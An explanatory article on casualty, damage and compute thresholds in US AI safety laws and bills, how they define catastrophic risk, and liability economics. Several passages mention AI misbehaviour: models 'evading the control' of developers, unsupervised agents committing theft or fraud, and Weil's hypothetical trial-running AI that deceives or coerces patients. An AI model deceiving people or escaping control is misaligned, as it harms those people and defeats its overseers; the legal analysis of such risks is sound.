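# Damage and size thresholds in AI liability and safety law

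## What a legal threshold does, and how AI law came to use them

A legal threshold is a fixed quantity, such as a speed limit or the bottom of a tax bracket, that determines whether a rule applies. Since 2024, US lawmakers have written thresholds into laws and bills about the most advanced artificial intelligence systems. Most of these laws and bills concern harm on the scale of 50 or 100 casualties, or $500 million to $1 billion in damage, and most apply only to AI models or companies above a certain size. California's Senate Bill (SB) 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are already law. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, would set similar rules nationwide. The European Union's AI Act also sorts models by size but sets no comparable figure for harm.

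### Liability after harm and duties before it

Law can discourage dangerous conduct by making people liable for the harm they cause, meaning that they have to pay for it. Usually, the injured person sues whoever caused the injury and collects money, called damages. Under negligence, the usual standard, the injured person has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. Under strict liability, taking care is no defence. For example, a demolition company that uses explosives generally has to pay for a neighbour's cracked wall even if its staff took every precaution. Under both standards, the case begins only after someone has suffered a loss.

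Lawmakers can also impose duties that apply before anyone is harmed. A restaurant owner has to keep the kitchen clean, and an inspector who finds rats can fine the owner even if no customer has ever fallen ill there. A fine like this, outside the criminal law, is called a civil penalty. The money goes to the government, not to a victim.

The AI statutes mostly work like the kitchen inspection. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a plan for managing the worst dangers of their models, report certain incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to *What is California's AI safety law?*, an explainer from the think tank Brookings. New York and Illinois follow the same pattern. *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, from the legislation-tracking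 company MultiState, notes that only the attorney general can enforce each of the three laws. None of them gives injured people a right to sue under the statute itself, known as a private right of action. The family of someone killed in an AI-assisted attack could not sue the developer for breaking SB 53, and would instead have to prove a claim under general law, such as negligence.

Brookings describes SB 53's standard for catastrophic risk as "a duty of care that regulators and courts can evaluate." This uses the term loosely, because in negligence law people owe a duty of care to those they might hurt, who can sue over a breach. Congress may consider a duty closer to the one in negligence law. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that Senate negotiators wanted a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe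 models.

### Training compute and frontier models

Developers train a modern AI model by using a large body of data to adjust its internal numbers until it performs well. This takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, which is called training compute and is measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs). One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of numbers with a decimal point.

Most of the US laws and bills set their threshold at 10^26 FLOP, counted as the total number of operations over the whole training process. FLOP is easy to confuse with FLOPS, which measures a chip's speed in operations per second. A chip that performed 10^15 operations per second would take more than 3,000 years to reach that total, while 10,000 such chips working together would take about four months.

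Most of these laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The definition depends on training compute, not capability, although the word "frontier" suggests the most capable systems of the day. Lawmakers use compute as a stand-in for capability because a developer can count it and can estimate it before training begins.

### Harm thresholds and coverage thresholds

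These laws use two kinds of threshold. A harm threshold sets how bad an outcome must be to count. In SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of a listed kind. A coverage threshold sets how big the model or company must be before the law applies. SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and reserves its heaviest duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million.

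A danger can pass one filter and fail the other. Suppose a start-up trains a small model on biology data, and a terrorist uses it to make a weapon that kills 200 people. The deaths far exceed the harm threshold, but the model is below the coverage threshold, so the start-up had no duties under SB 53. Now suppose a chatbot from one of the largest AI companies gives advice that leads to one person's death. The company has duties under the law, but a danger of that size is not a catastrophic risk, so the company's published plan does not have to address it.

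Critics of these laws often consider only one of the thresholds. Some say the $1 billion harm threshold is too high, but lowering it would not extend the law to the start-up. Changing the coverage threshold to include small models, as other critics want, would still leave the single death below the harm threshold.

### A risk to manage or an event to count

Lawmakers also use harm thresholds in two different ways. In SB 53, the threshold mainly describes a risk. A large developer must publish a plan explaining how it identifies, assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, even if no AI model has ever killed anyone. The threshold of 50 people helps determine which dangers the plan must cover. To check compliance, an official compares the plan with what the company does.

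In other rules, the threshold is a condition that an actual event must meet. In US terrorism insurance, for example, the federal government shares insurers' losses only after an attack has caused damage above a set sum. Illinois SB 3444, a 2026 bill, would apply this approach to AI. It would shield developers from liability for a critical harm (the bill's term for a catastrophe) if they had met stated conditions. The shield would matter only after the harm had happened, because until then nobody would have a claim to block.

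The difference affects what people have to prove. After an event, investigators can count the dead and insurers can estimate the losses, though they may dispute the total. With a risk, the developer has to judge how bad an accident or attack could get and how likely it is, often without a precedent. The casualty figure defines how bad the harm must be, but only the words "foreseeable and material" define how likely it must be, and they are far less exact. Two careful companies could therefore disagree about whether the same model poses a catastrophic risk.

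In October 2026 the press obtained a draft federal bill by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The bill would let the government block a model over a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. This threshold describes a risk, although the word "imminent" makes it sound like a response to a disaster. Officials could act before anyone had died. They would first have to persuade a federal court that the danger was real, as Stanciuc (2026) explained in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

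AI laws differ on whether an incident must cause actual harm before developers have to report it. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an analysis by the Washington non-profit Future of Privacy Forum, compared the state laws with the Great American AI Act, a federal draft of June 2026. Developers must report critical safety incidents, which the state laws define as requiring actual harm, such as death or bodily injury, but the federal draft left that requirement out.

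### How the thresholds spread

The compute threshold is older than the harm threshold. President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 used 10^26 operations to identify the most powerful models. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but state legislators kept using its figure. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), calls the order's threshold the reference point for most state bills. EU negotiators, who were working on their own rules at about the same time, also used it as a benchmark but settled on a lower figure.

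SB 1047, a 2024 California bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, combined the compute threshold with a harm threshold of mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. It attached demanding duties to these thresholds. Developers would have had to be able to shut their models down completely, and companies that rent out computing clusters would have had obligations of their own. Much of the industry fought the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He then commissioned an expert report, published in June 2025, that emphasized transparency. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, kept both kinds of threshold but attached much lighter duties to them.

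After that, drafters elsewhere mostly copied California's numbers. CSIS traces how the casualty figure fell from 100 to 50 in the final text of SB 53, and how legislators in New York and Illinois later adopted 50 as well. Anthropic's draft also uses California's figures. The agreement between these texts is therefore weak evidence that 50 deaths or $1 billion is the right threshold.

The main steps, with the position of each law and bill:

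- September 2024: Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a month after California's legislature passed it.
- 29 September 2025: Newsom signed SB 53, which took effect in January 2026.
- December 2025: Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the RAISE Act, which lawmakers then amended to bring it close to SB 53.
- Early 2026: An Illinois senator introduced SB 3444, the liability-shield bill.
- 4 June 2026: Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026) reported.
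- 6 July 2026: Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois SB 315, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*.
- 23 July 2026: Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, a stand-alone bill that they drew from their June draft.
- 16 October 2026: *Politico* published Anthropic's draft bill, which the company had been circulating among lawmakers.
- 19 November 2026: Three House members published a separate plan, the subject of the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

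Accounts of the RAISE Act differ depending on when they were written. In New York, a governor may sign a bill on the understanding that the legislature will later pass agreed changes, called a chapter amendment. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 allowed penalties of up to $30 million for repeat violations, and the amendment lowered that maximum to $3 million.

Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its safety-plan and audit duties start a year later, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The firm argues that the three state laws already amount to a national standard in practice, because they are so similar and the big developers operate in all three states.

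None of the federal texts is law. LegiScan's bill database entry, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), lists that bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Anthropic's text is still a draft, and the company has promised to rewrite its wording on preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. Preemption could matter more to the states than any other part of the federal proposals. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026), the journalist Shakeel Hashim points out that both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would preempt SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. Congress has been wary of broader preemption, and in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

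### The case for targeting

The first argument for a harm threshold is how bad the worst outcomes could be. A lawsuit after a biological attack cannot bring back the dead, and the damages might exceed what the developer could pay. Senator Mary Edly-Allen, who sponsored SB 315, said in a statement from the Illinois Senate Democrats that the law was about having safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs." A threshold also keeps the work manageable. If developers had to publish plans for every way a chatbot might upset or mislead someone, officials with limited time could easily miss the few pages on bioweapons.

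Coverage thresholds are meant to keep compliance costs from falling too heavily on small companies. Writing a safety plan and hiring an auditor cost money whatever the size of the company, so the same duty is a far greater burden on a firm with ten employees than on one with ten thousand. Brookings estimated that SB 53's rules for large developers reach only five to eight companies, which supporters consider a strength. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, defended the FRONTIER Act, which he co-sponsors, by arguing that lawmakers should not regulate every AI developer in the same way.

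The case for size thresholds depends on the biggest models being the most dangerous. If they are, a law can exempt thousands of small developers with very little loss of safety. Newsom doubted this in his veto message on SB 1047, warning that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous or more so. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same 10^26 threshold and adds a revenue test.

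## How the laws define a catastrophic harm

An AI-assisted disaster could kill hundreds of people without meeting SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. Besides reaching the casualty or damage threshold, the harm has to be of a kind the law covers, come from a single incident, have one of three listed causes and involve a material contribution by the developer. The law also excludes some risks that meet all of these conditions.

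The wording comes from the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), in the version Newsom signed. Lawmakers copied it into the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which amended New York's law in 2026, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). Davis Wright Tremaine calls the Illinois definition "virtually identical" to the other two. No court has interpreted any of the definitions yet, so any conclusion about how they apply to a particular case is based on a reading of the wording, and a judge could disagree.

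### Casualties or dollars

SB 53's threshold of more than 50 people counts deaths and serious injuries together, so an attack that killed 20 people and seriously injured 31 would meet it. The law does not define a serious injury. Summaries often leave out the injured. For example, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), an analysis of the bill for legislators, gives the threshold as "more than 50 deaths".

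The laws count casualties and property damage separately, so an accident with 40 serious injuries and $900 million in property damage would meet neither the casualty threshold nor the $1 billion alternative.

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), or SB 1047, was vaguer, referring to "mass casualties" without giving a number. Its alternative threshold of $500 million in damage would have risen each year with inflation. SB 53 has no such adjustment, so inflation will slowly lower its dollar threshold in real terms.

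### The kind of loss

SB 53 defines property as "tangible or intangible property". Buildings and power lines are tangible. Patents are intangible, and cryptocurrency probably is too.

Lost business is harder to count as a loss of property under SB 53. An airline whose computers fail for two days loses a lot of revenue, but it still owns all its planes. Lawyers call this pure economic loss, and in negligence cases courts usually treat it separately from property damage. They might well do the same under SB 53, in which case a shutdown could cost companies billions without counting towards the law's threshold.

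The law also excludes "loss of value of equity", which mainly means a fall in share prices. A large company's shares can lose a billion dollars within minutes, so without this exclusion, bad news about an AI product might have counted as a catastrophic harm. According to the committee's analysis, legislators added the exclusion late in the process, as one of several changes to address opponents' concerns.

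Some of the other texts are broader. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the RAISE Act as first passed, counted damages to "rights in money or property". The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), better known as SB 3444, uses the phrase "rights in property". SB 1047 simply referred to damage, which leaves more room to argue that lost revenue counts.

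### A single incident

Under the single-incident rule, the casualties or damage must come from one event. Ten accidents that each injure six people do not count as 60 injuries. SB 53 introduced this rule. It is absent from SB 1047, the RAISE Act as passed, and SB 3444, and SB 1047 expressly allowed for a "series of cyberattacks".

None of the laws defines an incident, so it is unclear whether an AI agent that breaks into five banks in one night has caused one incident or five. This could lead to disputes like the one over insurance for the World Trade Center. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the leaseholder argued that two planes meant two insured events, and therefore two payouts. Juries reached different answers for different insurers, depending on the wording of the policies.

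Under SB 53, the incident is probably the model's conduct rather than the developer's release of the model, because the law refers to an incident "involving a frontier model doing" one of the listed things. If the release were the incident, all the harm from a flawed model would count as arising from one incident, and the single-incident rule would exclude very little. A campaign by one AI agent, with one plan and one list of targets, is more likely to count as a single incident.

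SB 53's grammar is also ambiguous, because the words "arising from a single incident" come straight after the property damage, with no comma. Someone could argue that they apply only to property, and that deaths can therefore add up across many incidents. But the list of causes depends on the same words, so on this reading a risk of 51 deaths would count even without a listed cause, which legislators are unlikely to have wanted. The federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act* (FRONTIER Act, 2026), is clearer because a comma separates the phrase from the property damage, which suggests that it applies to people as well.

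### The listed causes

Under SB 53, the incident has to involve a frontier model doing at least one of the following:

- giving expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision
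- evading the control of its developer or user

The condition about human oversight leaves a large gap. Suppose hackers use a frontier model to write software that shuts down a regional power grid, and 200 people die. The model did not help with a CBRN weapon, it acted under the hackers' supervision, and it did not evade anyone's control. The attack therefore seems to fall outside SB 53, regardless of the number of deaths.

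SB 1047 would have covered this attack if the model had provided "precise instructions" for it, since a power grid is critical infrastructure. The FRONTIER Act would close part of the gap by adding cyber weapons to the CBRN list, which applies regardless of human direction. But the bill does not define a cyber weapon, so developers could dispute whether the term includes ordinary hacking tools.

SB 53 also mostly excludes accidents. An AI system that runs a chemical plant might misread a sensor and release a gas that injures 60 workers. This would not involve a weapon or a cyberattack, and it is hard to call it murder or assault without something like intent. The RAISE Act as passed and SB 1047 both had a broader category, which covered crimes that require intent, recklessness or gross negligence. SB 3444 also includes crimes of ordinary negligence. All three could cover some accidents, although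 a court would have to decide whether a person who acted as the model did would have been reckless or negligent.

The earlier texts were also narrower because none listed evading control as a separate cause. SB 1047 partly made up for this with a catch-all for other "grave harms to public safety and security" of comparable severity. SB 53 has no catch-all, which makes its scope more predictable but leaves out unforeseen kinds of disaster.

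### Material contribution

SB 53 also requires that the developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of the model materially contribute to the harm. Storage is on the list because a thief could copy a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and misuse them elsewhere. The developer's poor security might then have contributed to the attack.

A contribution can be material without being the only or main cause. Terrorists who got expert help from a model would still need a laboratory, materials and people willing to do the work. The law does not set a minimum share of responsibility, so developers and officials have to judge how much help counts as material.

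An early New York State Senate print of the bill would have connected harm inflicted by a person to the developer if the developer's activities had made it "substantially easier or more likely" for the person to inflict it. The version that passed was stricter. It connected the harm to the developer only if the developer's activities were a "substantial factor" in the harm, the person's conduct was a reasonably foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and better design, security or safety measures could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. A developer could therefore have avoided responsibility by showing that no reasonable safeguard would have helped.

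New York's 2026 amendment replaced the earlier wording with California's. The amended act expressly preserves developers' ability to argue that another person or factor was responsible.

### What the laws exclude

SB 53 excludes risks from information that the public could already get "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model, the law's term for a general-purpose AI model. The exclusion applies if a chatbot repeats a passage from a chemistry textbook. A harder case is a model that combines facts from 40 scientific papers into a working set of instructions. The exclusion probably would not apply, because each fact was public but the instructions were not.

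Information from another AI model does not count as public under this exclusion. Otherwise, one developer's careless release could excuse all the others. The FRONTIER Act keeps the exclusion but may weaken this part of it. SB 53 covers "expert-level assistance" with a weapon, while the federal bill covers "assistance that is not publicly available" and does not rule out other AI models as a public source. A developer could argue that its model's help was publicly available because a rival's free chatbot gave the same answer. However, the federal wording could also cover non-public help below expert level.

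The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, which would presumably include a lawful military operation that used a frontier model. The exclusion does not cover activity by state or foreign governments.

Finally, the law excludes harm involving a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. This mostly repeats the causal test, but it may reassure developers whose models are a small part of someone else's product.

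### Actual harm and the risk of harm

SB 1047, the RAISE Act as passed and SB 3444 all define a critical harm as an outcome, such as the death of 100 people. SB 53 and the laws that copied it instead define a "foreseeable and material risk" of an outcome. The word "material" has two meanings in that definition. A material risk is likely enough to matter, while a material contribution is a large enough part in causing the harm.

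This change matters less than it seems to for SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act, because their main duties also applied before any harm occurred. Both prohibited a developer from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. Whether a risk is unreasonable usually depends on what the developer could have done to reduce it, and perhaps on the model's benefits. A risk can be material, however, even if the developer has taken every sensible precaution.

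| Text | Defines | People killed or seriously injured | Financial alternative | Single-incident rule | Listed causes | Exclusions for public information, federal activity and equity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Actual harm | "Mass casualties", with no number | At least $500 million in damage, except for CBRN weapons | No | CBRN weapons; cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; serious crimes with limited human oversight; comparable harms | Public information only |
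| RAISE Act as passed | Actual harm | 100 or more | At least $1 billion in damages to rights in money or property | No | CBRN weapons; serious crimes with no meaningful human intervention | None |
| SB 53, RAISE Act as amended and SB 315 | Risk | More than 50 | More than $1 billion in property damage or loss | Yes | CBRN weapons; cyberattacks and four types of crime with no meaningful human oversight; evading control | All three |
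| SB 3444 | Actual harm | 100 or more | At least $1 billion in damages to rights in property | No | CBRN weapons; crimes, including negligent ones, with no meaningful human intervention | None |
| FRONTIER Act | Risk | More than 50 | More than $1 billion in property damage or loss | Yes | As in SB 53, plus cyber weapons | All three |

SB 53 contains two versions of its definition. The second applies to protections for employees who report dangers, and refers to foundation models instead of frontier models. This removes the training compute minimum, so an employee of a frontier developer can also raise concerns about the developer's smaller models.

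### Four cases

SB 53 is about risk, so the practical question in each case is whether a large developer would have to plan for this kind of event.

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI and the Secret Service blamed a North Korean group called TraderTraitor (Greig, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, 2026), but North Korea denied responsibility. The breach began in June, when a Binance engineer downloaded malware while trying to install a well-known AI coding tool, according to *Binance CEO says 'months-long campaign' led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026). The hackers also used fake job interviews and what Binance called "compromised internal AI tooling". The AI tools helped them reach the devices of engineers who worked on the exchange's wallets, according to *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to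 Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (EconoTimes, 2026).

The loss was more than six times SB 53's threshold, and cryptocurrency is probably intangible property. Binance reported that it had replenished 98% of the affected token assets by 31 October, but the assets were still stolen. It is less clear whether the theft meets the single-incident rule. It was probably one theft that followed months of preparation, but Binance described the campaign as "not a single isolated breach", which might help a developer argue that there were several incidents.

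The case does not meet the causal requirement because people planned and directed the theft, so it was not an AI model acting without meaningful human oversight. The hijacked tool also does not seem to have evaded the control of its user, Binance, since "evading" suggests that the model itself got away, and here the hackers took it over. The developer could also dispute whether the tool made a material contribution, since the hackers had several other ways in. If an AI agent had carried out the same theft on its own, the answer would probably be different, and large developers have to consider that risk.

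In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks. No frontier model was involved, but an AI coding agent could one day send out a similar update without anyone checking it. Companies might lose billions of dollars in business with very little property damage.

One faulty update looks like a single incident. The main problem is that cancelled flights and missed sales are probably not damage to property. The companies would have a stronger argument if the update had permanently destroyed valuable data. The fall in the software company's own share price would not count in any case.

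Broadening the definition to include lost business would not be enough to cover the outage, which would also need a listed cause. An honest mistake is not a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft, so the outage would have a listed cause only if the agent had evaded someone's control. SB 1047's catch-all might have covered the outage, but only if a court had agreed that the disruption was as severe as mass casualties or a major attack.

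If criminals used a frontier model to impersonate company executives and tricked 1,000 businesses into sending them $2 million each, the losses would total $2 billion, twice SB 53's threshold. Theft by false pretence is one of the crimes the law lists. But under the single-incident rule, the losses couldn't be added together, and each fraud would reach only 0.2% of the threshold.

The frauds would also fail the causation requirement if the criminals chose the victims and supervised the calls. If an AI agent ran the whole scheme by itself, prosecutors could argue that the scheme was one incident with 1,000 victims. This argument is plausible, but legislators did not define "incident".

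The result might have been different under the RAISE Act as passed. It had no single-incident rule, so a court could have added up the losses, provided the model had acted with no meaningful human intervention.

**Deaths linked to chatbots.** Suppose 60 people die by suicide over two years, each after long conversations with the same chatbot. Families have already sued chatbot companies over individual deaths. The 60 deaths exceed SB 53's figure, but each is a separate incident.

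The deaths must also have a cause that the law covers. Encouraging someone to commit suicide is usually a different crime from murder or assault, and the chatbot has not evaded anyone's control. Material contribution would be hard to prove as well, since investigators would have to separate the chatbot's influence from everything else in each person's life. Most of these deaths would therefore fall outside the law even without the single-incident rule.

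### The objection about cumulative harm

The frauds and the chatbot deaths show why critics dislike the single-incident rule. A thousand deaths spread over several years are as great a harm as a thousand deaths in one explosion. Cumulative harm is also easier to miss. Police forces in 30 countries might each investigate a few frauds without realising that the same model was used in all of them, while the developer's records could show the pattern.

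The Legal Examiner makes the broader complaint that the duty to report incidents in Illinois's SB 315 does not cover harms like those alleged in two lawsuits. One accuses the insurer Cigna of using an algorithm to deny tens of thousands of claims without individual review by doctors. The other alleges that Meta used AI to choose which employees to lay off, and that the software disproportionately selected people who had disabilities or had taken medical, parental or family leave. These harms fall outside the duty partly because of the single-incident rule, but also because they do not result from a cause the law lists and many of the people affected have not suffered a physical injury.

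Supporters of the rule can reply that other law already deals with these harms. SB 53's duties add to existing law and "do not limit any rights or remedies" under it. New York and Illinois have the same provision. Fraud remains a crime, a bereaved family can still sue for negligence, and the employees in the Meta case are relying on discrimination and labour laws that don't concern frontier models.

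Adding up every harm would also create a practical problem. If a model has 500 million users and contributes to a serious injury for one in every five million, 100 people are injured. If all those injuries counted together, whether a model met the threshold would depend largely on how many people used it. Almost any successful general-purpose model might then count as posing a catastrophic risk, and the plans developers must publish would no longer focus on the worst dangers.

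This is a good reason to keep cumulative harm out of a law about catastrophes, but existing law may still handle such harm poorly. Lawsuits mostly come after the damage, and each family has to prove its own case. Many victims of small frauds will never sue a developer, because a lawyer would cost more than they lost. A separate duty to look for patterns of harm and report them could help without changing the definition of catastrophic risk.

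The reply also depends on other law remaining available. SB 3444 would remove some of it by shielding developers that met its conditions from liability for critical harms. The lack of a single-incident rule could then help developers. If a court added up the losses from 1,000 frauds by an unsupervised AI agent and reached $2 billion, the total could count as a critical harm, and the developer might owe nothing to victims it would otherwise have been liable to.

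## Why very large losses might need their own rule, and how the figure is chosen

People who have to pay for the harm they cause have a reason to prevent it, but only up to the amount they can pay. This limit is the main economic reason for treating very large losses differently. The Harvard economist Steven Shavell worked out its consequences in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). He called people "judgment-proof" if they could not pay the full damages they might owe, even if they could pay a large part.

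### Why a firm may spend too little on safety

Suppose a firm worth $20 billion runs a 0.1% risk of causing $100 billion in harm. The expected harm (the size of the harm times its probability) is $100 million. But the firm cannot lose more than it has, so its expected liability is only 0.1% of $20 billion, or $20 million.

Suppose a $50 million precaution would remove the risk completely. Society would gain, because the precaution costs less than the $100 million of expected harm it would prevent. But the firm would spend $50 million to save $20 million, so it won't take the precaution if it cares only about money.

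In Shavell's model, x is the cost of the care a firm takes, p(x) is the probability of an accident at that level of care, L is the loss if an accident happens, and y is the firm's assets. The best level of care for society minimises x + p(x)L. Under strict liability, a firm with assets smaller than the loss instead minimises roughly x + p(x)y. The firm in the example has assets worth a fifth of the loss, so it will buy a precaution only if each dollar spent prevents more than $5 of expected harm. It will not buy the $50 million precaution, which prevents $2 of expected harm per dollar.

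Negligence law gives firms a somewhat stronger incentive to take precautions, because a firm that takes proper care owes nothing. Suppose a $15 million precaution would halve the risk and courts treat it as proper care. Under strict liability, it would cut the firm's expected liability from $20 million to $10 million, saving less than the precaution costs. Under negligence, it would remove the whole $20 million, so the firm would buy it. The $50 million precaution would still cost the firm more than it saved under either standard.

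Limited assets also encourage firms to take up dangerous activities. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses. An AI developer could likewise profit from releasing a model that does more expected harm than good. Once a disaster is big enough to bankrupt the developer, any further harm costs the developer nothing. The law professor Gabriel Weil made this point in Noema magazine with the example of an AI system that kills a million people.

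### Insurance and other remedies

The firm has little reason to buy insurance against the full $100 billion. If the risk were annual, a fair premium would be $100 million a year, and $80 million of that would cover losses the firm would not have to pay if it were uninsured.

A government could make insurance compulsory, which works well if the insurer can check what precautions the firm takes, since the firm could then spend $50 million on safety to avoid a $100 million premium. If the insurer cannot check, the premium stays the same whatever the firm does, and the firm may become less careful than it was without insurance because its own $20 billion is no longer at stake. Shavell points out that insurers can easily verify that a nuclear plant has installed a safety device, but may struggle to tell how well it trains its operators. AI developers' precautions include both kinds.

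In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), Cristian Trout, who works at a company that underwrites AI risks, is more optimistic about insurers, though only under certain conditions. He argues that insurance can reduce harm most in catastrophic accidents that hurt people other than the customer. Unlike customers, bystanders can't punish a company for an unreliable product by going elsewhere. Managers also tend to underestimate rare disasters and may expect the government to rescue the company. Trout therefore recommends compulsory cover limited to catastrophic risks, preferably from a single specialised insurer jointly owned by the developers. He doubts that such an insurer would form without a government mandate.

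No insurer currently offers anything like $100 billion of liability cover to one company, so an insurance mandate could not close the whole gap in the example. Requiring every developer to hold $100 billion in assets would close it, but would exclude nearly all of them. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, warns that asset requirements can exclude parties who ought to be allowed to operate. In his earlier paper, he describes a chemical plant that could cause several million dollars in losses but has expected losses of only about $100,000. A small firm might be willing to pay $100,000 to run it.

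Courts can also reach the assets of a firm's owners, which matters because a large company can put a dangerous project into a subsidiary with little money of its own. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024), the March 2024 version of the bill would have required courts to ignore such corporate structures in some cases, including when a developer had used them to limit its liability unreasonably.

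The remaining remedy is safety regulation, which applies before any harm happens. Shavell considers it a direct way to make up for weak deterrence, but its value depends on whether officials know which precautions to require. It also does not make firms pay for the risk that remains after they comply. SB 53 is a weak form of this remedy because it sets no standard for what a developer's safety plan must achieve.

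### Where this theory would put a threshold

If the reason for a special rule is that the wrongdoer cannot pay, the rule should apply only to losses larger than the wrongdoer can pay. For the $20 billion firm, the threshold would be $20 billion plus any insurance. A $1 billion loss would hurt that firm, but the firm could pay for it, so ordinary liability should deter the firm reasonably well. For a start-up worth $50 million, the same reasoning gives a threshold of $50 million. The $1 billion figure in SB 53 is a twentieth of what the large firm could pay and 20 times what the start-up could pay.

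No fixed figure can match both. A formula based on each firm's assets could, but it would be awkward to use because a company's market value can halve within weeks. The value would probably also fall sharply on news of a disaster, just when a court needed the number. The theory also does not explain why AI laws apply their heaviest duties to companies with large revenues, which are usually the best able to pay. That choice needs a different justification, such as the greater danger of their models.

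A fixed threshold makes more sense as a rough measure of what insurers will cover across a whole industry. Catastrophes might also need special treatment even if the developer could pay for all the damage, because money cannot restore the dead and the developer might misjudge the risk. Neither reason implies a particular dollar threshold.

### Weil's alternative: large damages in small cases

Weil would address very large losses without a harm threshold. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, he argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes in which compensation would be impossible. He therefore wants courts to award punitive damages earlier, in smaller cases. These are payments on top of compensation, and courts usually reserve them for especially bad conduct.

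Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* describes an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. The system fails to recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives or coerces some into taking part, and they fall ill. Their injuries are limited, but the developer could not have been confident that a deceptive system would do only limited damage. Under Weil's proposal, the patients could collect damages for the larger risk as well as for their illness.

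His formula for one plaintiff's share of the punitive damages is:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

N is the expected harm that could never be compensated, CP is the plaintiff's own compensation, and CT is the total compensable harm that the developer's conduct was expected to cause. The last term measures how closely the plaintiff's injury is connected to the catastrophic risk. EP is the elasticity for this injury. It equals 1 if precautions that halve the injury also halve the catastrophic risk, and 0.2 if they cut the catastrophic risk by only 10%. EA is the average elasticity for all the compensable harms.

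Suppose N is $500 million, the compensable harm totals $10 million, and one patient's compensation is $1 million, or a tenth of that harm. If the patient's injury has 1.5 times the average elasticity, the patient receives $500 million × 0.1 × 1.5, or $75 million, in punitive damages. Another patient with the same compensation, but whose injury has half the average elasticity, would receive $25 million.

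The advantage is that a developer could reduce its punitive damages only by reducing N, the catastrophic risk, or by preventing every minor injury. Weil suggests that safety testers estimate N by finding ways a model might cause a catastrophe, then judging whether the model is capable of each and, if so, how likely it would be to do it. Juries would have to rely on what the developer knew or should have known when it trained or released the model, and ignore what they learned from the accident.

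Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, raises four objections to the proposal. It would be a new use of punitive damages and might violate constitutional due process. Suitable smaller cases may be hard to find. Courts' estimates would be inconsistent and would leave out much of what experts know. Developers facing an unpredictable award might hire better lawyers instead of improving safety.

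The constitutional objection is serious. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court held that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation will be valid. The first patient's award is 75 times the compensation. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the court barred juries from using punitive damages to punish a defendant directly for harming people outside the case. Weil's damages are for a risk to everyone, and most of those people are not in court. A legislature could create a new remedy, but the constitutional limits would still apply.

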